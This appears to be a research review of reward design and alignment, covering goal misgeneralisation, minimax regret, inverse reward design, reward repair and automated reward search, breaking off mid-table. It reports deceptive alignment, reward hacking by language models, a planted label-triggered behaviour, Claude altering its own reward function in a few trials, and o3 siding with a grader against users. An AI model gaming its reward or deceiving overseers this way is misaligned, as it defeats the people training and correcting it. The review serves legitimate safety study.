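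Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective. An inner loop can therefore maximise its reward exactly and still fail at inner alignment, for example by producing a robot that plans routes to the corner.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent with the objective "reach something red" would earn just as much. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, that agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in general. In one variety, deceptive alignment, the network models the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some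 other end. They also say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood.

### Can the two objectives be compared?

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* objects that a mesa-objective cannot "agree" with a base objective, because the base objective scores a whole policy while the mesa-objective scores a plan or action that one policy is considering. The post argues that it makes no sense to talk of closing a gap between the two without a rule for translating between them.

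A commenter on the same post supplies such a rule for many cases. Suppose the base objective is an average over tasks,

f(π) = average over tasks x of u(x, π(x)),

where u scores the output π(x) that the policy gives for task x. For each output, take the highest internal score of any plan that leads to it. Both functions now score outputs for a given task, so we can compare them. In a home with the bin by the window, u ranks the bin above the corner, and the internal score of the misdirected robot ranks the corner above the bin.

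The rule works for the inner loop because a return is an expected sum of per-step rewards. It may not work for the outer loop, because the fitness function of Singh and colleagues scores an agent's whole history, and such a score need not break down into scores for separate outputs. The objection therefore limits how widely the terms apply, but it does not affect the corner problem, which requires only two policies that behave differently.

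The distinction between inner and outer problems applies most naturally to actor–critic agents that plan. Such an agent learns a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. If the agent picks the plan that its critic rates highest, the critic's ratings serve as its working objective. The outer problem is then a reward function that gives high reward to bad behaviour, and the inner problem is a critic that inaccurately rates plans the agent has never tried. Reward corrects the critic only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function. Similarly, people may refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

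Greater skill can make the inner problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with a learned model of the world and a biased learned model of reward. As its model of the world improves, the policy pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### Goal misgeneralisation in experiments

A policy can pursue the wrong goal without doing any internal search. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. It occurs when a model in a new setting keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but acts in a way that fits a different goal. If the model breaks down instead, that is a capability failure.

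*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and earns reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The agent's actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it would be hard to name one objective for the whole agent.

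An agent can often get the coin without pursuing it, so counting coins can hide the failure. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50% of levels where the coin's position was random. A trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and the small difference may come only from its skill at staying alive.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. Another of their examples is Gopher, a language model that learned from ten sample dialogues to ask for the values of unknown variables, but also asked the user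 what 6 was when given "6 + 2".

More varied training often helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. This fix depends on the designer knowing which feature needs to vary, or varying it by luck.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent ends up with. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some for one goal and others for two goals in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and colours it had not encountered in training. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

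Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a designer can't assume that one kind of feature always dominates. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and that swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If an outer loop keeps training the same network while it revises the reward, discarded rewards may still influence the policy.

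### Training on the situations with the most regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose changing the training situations instead of the reward. They call each situation, such as a maze with a particular layout, a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best true return. For the robot, homes with the bin in the corner are non-distinguishing, and all others are distinguishing.

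Let distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels, but real training stops somewhere near the maximum, say within ε of it. With returns between 0 and 1, their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy

- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and
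- falls more than βC short of the best true return in deployment.

In the proof, this policy follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up only a share α of training, so the policy's average training loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

Suppose 1% of the robot's training homes now have the bin elsewhere, and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. The corner policy averages 0.99 in training, which is within that tolerance, but then loses 0.9 in use. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones, not how often training finds it.

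The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π; θ) = best possible true return in θ − true return of π in θ.

An adversary, in practice another algorithm, picks the distribution of levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and training reduces that regret. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return under every deployment distribution over the same levels.

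A policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, with zero regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever mix of levels it encounters. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in any home where the bin is not in the corner, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes it, however rare those homes were in the original training mix.

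The guarantee is strong because it excludes large losses of every kind, including those from incompetence, so a policy that meets it must do well on every level. If the policy cannot observe the level, the bound weakens by the amount of regret that no single policy could avoid. It also weakens if the adversary only approximately maximises regret. Regret is a better objective for the adversary than low return, because an adversary that minimises return may concentrate on levels where no policy can do well.

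Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions that matter for reward design. The first is that the training system can produce distinguishing levels, though nobody has to know in advance which levels those are. If the simulator puts every bin in the corner, the adversary has no distinguishing level to choose. The second is that the reward is reliable in those levels. If the reward were flawed, the adversary would still use it to measure regret, and could steer training towards the situations where exploiting the flaw yields the most reward.

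#### How close current methods come

Experiments tested the idea on three grid tasks with a simulated mouse. Cheese usually lies in the top-left corner in the first task and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests in training but 10 keys and 3 chests in deployment. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. It kept failing on the corner and chest tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough on the dish task.

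They compared it with two methods that favour levels with high regret. PLR⊥ stores such levels and replays them, and ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels. On the corner task, every version of these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When an exact solver supplied the best possible return for each level, ACCEL succeeded on all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

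Without a solver, the methods estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest the agent had ever achieved there. On the chest task, this misled ACCEL so badly that domain randomisation did better. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely does well there by luck, and the estimate understates its regret. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. The theorem holds for ideal training, and these failures occurred because the methods lacked access to the right levels or an accurate measure of regret, both of which an ideal adversary would have.

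### Correct rewards and wrong habits in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar trained language models with a reward that was right on every training example (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, August 2026). They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

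Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% after training on multiple-choice questions with shuffled options. When the correct answer was always A during training, it scored only 31%, where guessing would score 25%, and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn to favour A under the same reward. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model was larger than some of these Qwen models.

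Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway, so the training had not simply destroyed their ability to do mathematics. For Qwen2.5 3B, another language model judged that this mismatch occurred on 66% of the test questions, while a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it on 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both measures were much lower after ordinary training, at 6% and 0% respectively. Always choosing A takes no skill, so it is a much simpler wrong goal than running to the end of a CoinRun level.

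Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. This nearly eliminated the mismatch in Qwen2.5 3B. But in two of three runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. Retesting only on mathematics could have missed this remaining preference for A.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a more extreme case. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answers correctly when a question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with the label B, accuracy fell from 40% to 0, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. In a version that used years as labels, training on 2025 tasks left performance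 poor on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not fix performance on 2027 tasks. The researchers planted these behaviours, so the results show that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

### Does a policy ever aim at its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner accepts that a policy may pursue something other than its reward, and argues that reward in policy-gradient training mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, it has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. This need not give the robot a goal of getting reward, any more than training it in a blue room need give it a goal of being near blue walls.

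Training selects policies for high reward, but the policies it produces may not seek reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the bin or, in the training homes, the corner. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things.

If that is right, designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe for a policy to maximise. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, also by Turner, compares a training signal to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. It adds that a policy that cared only about high evaluations would search for mistakes in the evaluator. The hungry bird in Sorg and colleagues' corridors supports the chisel view, since it ate far more with a reward that would count as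 a failure of outer alignment. But the chisel view lacks a dependable way to predict what a policy will value after training. Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history is a start, but they have tested it only on agents in small mazes.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test may not meet this definition, because it may just have found an unintended way to pass. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner does think reward optimisers are more likely now than in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is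 before reinforcement learning begins. One commenter on the post argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models pursue the grader's approval or the intended goal. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained models on invented documents that made them believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Successive versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as the run went on.

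Siding with a grader is a weaker behaviour than seizing control of a reward signal, so the result does not show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. But it is evidence against the expectation that reward will stay a minor motive, at least for models that can reason about how people grade them. A test in which the grader was right would not have revealed the change, because both kinds of model would have earned the same score.

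## The case for reading a reward as evidence about the goal

When a designer tests a reward in some training homes and keeps it because they like how the robot behaves, they have approved only that behaviour in those homes. Many other rewards would have produced the same behaviour there but might produce different behaviour in situations the homes did not contain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) conclude that an agent should work out which goals could have led the designer to choose that reward, and act carefully where those goals call for different actions, rather than maximise the reward literally.

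The optimal reward problem assumed a limited agent and a designer who knew the goal. Here the designer is limited instead. In the paper's main example, Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly along dirt paths and stay off the grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought about, and drives into it.

### The designer as an imperfect outer loop

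Suppose that the reward for a run is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let w* be the weights that express Alice's true goal and w̃ the weights she writes down. Training on w̃ in the training environment produces runs with average features φ̃, and the true value of that behaviour is w*·φ̃. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chooses w̃ with probability

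P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Alice therefore acts as an outer loop that makes mistakes. The better the behaviour a reward produces in training, the more likely she is to choose it, and β sets how reliably she chooses the better reward. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she is 2.7 times as likely to choose one reward over another if the behaviour it produces is worth 1 more to her.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible goal w, given what Alice wrote:

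P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the robot sees Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every reward Alice could have written, where φ is the behaviour each one would have produced. Including Z(w) means that the chosen behaviour is judged against the alternatives, so a goal doesn't look likely just because it rates all behaviour highly.

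Z(w) is also the hard part to compute, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem and there may be infinitely many terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a limited sample of rewards. The second sums over possible runs instead of rewards, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a goal from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in the training environment and treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

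### A terrain missing from training

An example with invented numbers shows how the robot becomes wary of lava. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over four squares of dirt or two squares of grass. Each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. Alice's true penalty per square may be 1 or 3 for grass and 0 or 10 for lava, and the four combinations are equally likely at first. The reward she writes can use any of these combinations. She sets the penalties to 3 for grass and 0 for lava, and the robot takes the dirt route.

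If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route scores −4 and the grass route −6, so with β = 1 Alice picks a reward that leads to the dirt route 88% of the time. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route scores −2 and she picks such a reward only 12% of the time. Seeing her pick one therefore raises the probability that the grass penalty is 3 from 50% to 88%. Neither route crosses lava, so her choice is equally likely whatever the lava penalty is, and the probability that it is 10 stays at 50%, even though she set it to 0 in her reward.

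On a new map, the robot can take a short route across two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a long route across eight squares of dirt.

| Route | If lava costs 0 | If lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −2 | −12 | −7 | −12 |
| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average of the possible rewards does too, because that average is itself a single reward with a penalty of 5 for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples rewards from the posterior and chooses the route whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. This route goes round the lava.

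Adding a constant to a reward does not change which route it favours, but it can change which reward looks worst, and so which route a worst-case planner picks. Suppose the robot scores each route relative to the short one. The short route then always scores 0, while the long route scores −6 if lava is harmless and +4 if it is not. The long route's worst score is below 0, so the robot takes the short route across the lava. The robot needs a sensible reference point, and the best one in the researchers' tests was the behaviour from training. In the example, that is the four-square dirt route, and with this reference the robot again goes round the lava.

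### The 2017 tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In another version, it had two sensors whose readings matched on all the training terrain, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

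A harder version had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

These were small worlds in which the robot could plan exactly. The caution is also indiscriminate. The researchers point out that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

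### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). In their example, Alice designs a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best one in training. Overnight flights never caused a problem in training, so she forgets to penalise them, and the program later buys one.

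Inverse reward design would leave the program unsure about overnight flights, because Alice's final choice shows only which training flight she likes best. The active version has her choose from small sets of rewards, including some that lead to second-rate flights. One question offers two rewards, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

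The algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

(uncertainty about Alice's answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if her true goal were known).

Subtracting the second term rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would find them hard. Comparisons can also reveal more than a single choice does. A perfectly reliable designer who picks one of four candidate rewards can give only four different answers, while a series of pairwise comparisons can distinguish all 24 rankings.

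In tests with a simulated designer, as few as five small random questions led to better choices in new environments than full inverse reward design did. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. Even when the designer saw only simple weighted-sum rewards, the method could infer a goal in which features interacted. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question helps with a feature that is missing from the training environment. In the lava example, all the candidate rewards would lead to routes without lava, so Alice's answers would provide no information about lava.

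Assistance games go further by letting the agent learn from the user while it works. The user and the agent share one goal, which only the user knows, and the agent treats what the user does as evidence about it. At the junction in the lava example, suppose the robot can ask the user about lava for a penalty of 1. Half the time it learns that lava is harmless and takes the short route, and otherwise it goes round. On average this is worth −6, including the penalty, which is better than the −7 and −8 available without asking. A robot that considered only the worst case would not ask, because asking and then going round is worth −9, while going round without asking is worth −8.

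In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note that assistance games can remove the incentive to deceive the user, because the agent's success depends on what the user really wants. This relies on the agent interpreting the user's actions correctly.

### When a reasonable proxy becomes a hacked one

Two recent methods replace the probability distribution over goals with something simpler. Both draw on the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). Since almost no useful proxy is unhackable, Laidlaw and colleagues ask instead whether the proxy is reasonable for familiar behaviour, meaning that of a reference policy such as an imitation of human drivers.

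A proxy is r-correlated if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits,

average of [(proxy reward − its mean)/σ_proxy × (true reward − its mean)/σ_true] = r, with r > 0.

The σ terms are standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Without the condition on r, training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as reward hacking.

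In a traffic simulation, for instance, a few self-driving cars help manage the flow of other vehicles, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed uses the self-driving cars to block a slip road, so traffic already on the motorway speeds past while other drivers wait to join. The definition allows this because it doesn't limit how far the proxy and true rewards can differ in situations the reference policy never reaches.

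### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g to add to it. In each round, their method, PBRR, trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects runs from it and from a reference policy. A person then says which run in each pair is better, and the algorithm adjusts g to minimise the sum of three terms:

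- the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward;
- λ₁ × the average squared correction to both runs, over pairs that the original reward ranked correctly;
- λ₂ × the average squared correction to the preferred run, over pairs that it ranked wrongly.

The second term discourages changes where the designer's reward already agreed with the person. To fix a mistake, the algorithm could raise the reward of the better run or lower the reward of the worse one, and the third term favours lowering. This suits rewards that overrate some behaviour, as the bleach reward does. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so they do not permanently prevent other corrections.

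One comparison is sometimes enough to correct a robot's choice. Suppose a robot has 100 options, and the designer's reward wrongly ranks a poor option first and the best option second. A person prefers the reference policy's option to the poor one, so the algorithm lowers the poor one's reward and the robot switches to the best. If the algorithm compared random pairs instead, it would need about 50 comparisons on average before one included the poor option. But if the second-ranked option is only slightly better than the reference, the person's next comparison agrees with the reward, and the algorithm stops correcting it before the robot reaches the best option.

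Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. Under the corrected reward, every run of the best policy scores at least as high as any reference run. That reward matches all the person's comparisons, so the person must also rate those runs at least as highly. The proof assumes that the person compares every possible pair of runs without error, judging each run by how far its actions fell short of the best available. It also assumes that the correction fits every answer and that training finds the best policy.

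A second theorem covers a version of PBRR that explores more widely, for tasks where the true return is a weighted sum of known features. This version's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds about halves the average regret per round. The researchers did not test this version, because the extra exploration is intractable in complex tasks.

The experiments tested the simpler version of PBRR on four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and watering tomatoes in a grid. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. After two repairs, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched ordinary RLHF on traffic. It also beat its reference policy on all four.

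The tomato task shows why starting from the designer's reward can help. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward function learned by ordinary RLHF gave reward for standing on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry. PBRR, which starts from the designer's reward, avoided this mistake.

The number of comparisons per round ranged from 361 on the traffic and tomato tasks to 6,241 on the pandemic task. The researchers say that asking human experts for so many would be prohibitively expensive. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse.

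### Training against every correlated reward

Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy. Without asking for more feedback, they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption.

Scale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any reward with correlation r can then be written as

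R = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is uncorrelated with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An imaginary adversary chooses e to hurt the policy as much as possible. The policy's true return then exceeds the reference policy's by at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is the policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Some of that difference raises the proxy reward, and the adversary can make the rest as harmful as the correlation allows.

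Suppose P = 1 and χ² = 2. If r is 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the policy is better than the reference by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If r is 0.6, it gives −0.2, and the policy may be worse. The theorem requires that the policy only go to places the reference policy sometimes goes. Elsewhere, as with lava, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

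ORPO, an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues, maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on √χ². In the traffic task, this max-min method had a much better worst-case return than ORPO, at −268 compared with about −19,600. But the reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so the formula does not guarantee that the max-min policy is better than the reference. An exact optimiser would never finish below 0, but in practice both the training and the estimates of the policy's visits are approximate.

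The true returns in the simulations, where higher is better, are a more practical measure of how much performance is lost through caution. Both ORPO and max-min use a neural network to estimate how often the policy visits each state. Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with that network trained more thoroughly.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better estimates | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
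| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not tested | 16.32 |

Max-min improved on the reference policy by about a quarter less than standard ORPO did on traffic and tomatoes, and by about a third less on the language model. On the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy and max-min did better. The comparison favours ORPO, because the researchers chose its settings using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. With better estimates, ORPO did no better than max-min on any of the four tasks. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from recognising unfamiliar behaviour more accurately, which makes either method more cautious.

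A bad guess for r can hurt performance much more. On the traffic task, Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. Designers could estimate r if they knew the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

The method also protects the user only if the true reward is in its candidate set. A variant limits the set to weighted sums of known features, which makes the policy less cautious. This variant's worst-case return was positive when computed over the proxy's features, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the calculation included the other features in the true rewards, such as the political damage from lockdowns. Inverse reward design has the same weakness,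 since the robot can never infer a goal that has zero probability under its prior.

### Goals and mistakes look alike

All these methods treat something a person did, such as writing a reward or choosing between two runs, as evidence of what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that actions alone are not enough to infer what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward R paired with a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

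For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Someone who always walks round lava may want to avoid it and plan well, may want to touch it but always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and walk round it out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching for longer does not help an observer choose between them. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, then whatever policy the observer follows, some possible reward would give that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

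When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together. In one very short description, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of human goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. This part of the argument is less formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

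Inverse reward design has this problem because the probability that Alice writes a given reward depends only on the product of β and w*. A designer with goal w* who tries to succeed therefore writes the same rewards, with the same probabilities, as a designer with the opposite goal who tries to fail. The method rules out the second designer by assuming that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves argue that such assumptions are necessary and can be reasonable. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions about how goals lead to actions. Designers could build these assumptions into an agent. That Alice is trying to succeed is a mild assumption of this kind.

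Assuming that her mistakes are random is riskier. Suppose that in the training homes, one reward leads the robot to scratch the furniture behind the door, while another produces equally good cleaning without scratches. Alice never looks behind the door and happens to choose the first. The robot initially treats it as equally likely that scratches lower her utility by 2 or don't affect it. With β = 1, a designer who minded the scratches and had noticed them would choose the first reward only 12% of the time, while one who did not mind would choose it half the time. The robot therefore lowers the probability that scratches matter from 50% to 19%, and a higher β would lower it further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study models of the designer that include such systematic mistakes. Asking Alice to compare more rewards would not correct the robot's conclusion unless she also looked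 behind the door.

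## Does the score that selects rewards match what people want?

A program that ran the outer loop for Alice would also miss the scratched furniture, unless its score covered scratches. Researchers can find out how often an outer score Û misses something that matters to users by running the loop and asking people about the policies it produces. The score only has to rank a good policy first among those the search finds. It does not have to be unhackable, which would rule out any disagreement with the user's goal.

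Researchers call this loop iterative reward design, or sometimes, as a joke, "graduate student descent". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, divides the automated version into five stages:

1. A language model writes several candidate rewards as short programs, based on a description of the task and usually the code of the environment.
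2. Automatic checks discard programs that do not run. Some methods also discard rewards that rank failed runs above successful ones.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. The system scores the trained policies.
5. It keeps the best reward, or a few good ones, and the language model revises them using feedback from training.

In one round on a task where a simulated robot arm presses a button, a language model wrote eight rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. The language model then revised the best reward, using a record of how each of that reward's terms changed during training. Û is first used at stage 4, and the rest of the loop depends on it.

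### Rewards tuned by hand

Human designers usually search for a reward function by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues showed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works badly with others. They found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study.

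Sorg and colleagues deliberately fit the reward to the learner. The small penalties that helped Singh and colleagues' hungry agent might not help an agent with different initial Q-values. Overfitting to the learner does harm when somebody reuses the reward with a new algorithm, because the reward was scored using the old one.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole run. Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot 1 point for each step it holds dirt over the bin and 5 points for dropping it in, which ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the dirt forever returns 10 points and dropping it at once returns 5, even though dropping it looks like the better action. A designer who watched the trained robot would notice this mistake, but an automated loop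 would detect it only if its score counted the dirt in the bin.

### Eureka and its metric

Most automated systems follow Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2024. In each round, a language model writes a batch of reward functions, and Eureka keeps the one whose trained policy gets the best task score. It therefore needs a fitness metric, a program that scores how well a trained policy does the task.

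By such metrics, automated search often beats human designers. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on six simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a reward for success alone scores 0 and the reward written by the environment's designers scores 1. Eureka averaged 1.46 and their own method averaged 2.49. Without one cabinet task, those averages fall to 1.13 and 1.36. On one task with a robot hand, Eureka did worse than the designers' reward.

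In these tests, the metric that selected the rewards also measured the results. For example, the metric for a simulated ant was forward speed. The scores show that the search can make the ant faster, but not whether people would want it to move that way.

### Replacing the metric with a judge

Writing a fitness metric can be as hard as writing a reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a racing agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had no formula for good sportsmanship, so they asked a vision-language model to compare the trained agents.

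In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each of the five. The vision-language model used video and driving data to compare all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round.

To test the model as a judge, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from these rounds. They agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. When the model was given only video, its agreement with them fell to 63.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The people had also seen only video, so the model needed more information than they did to reach similar verdicts.

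The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. One wrote a single reward per round, so the judge had nothing to compare. The other kept the judge but replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's. The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand.

| Final agents, out of 10 | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
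|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within the conduct limits | 10 | 8 | 3 |
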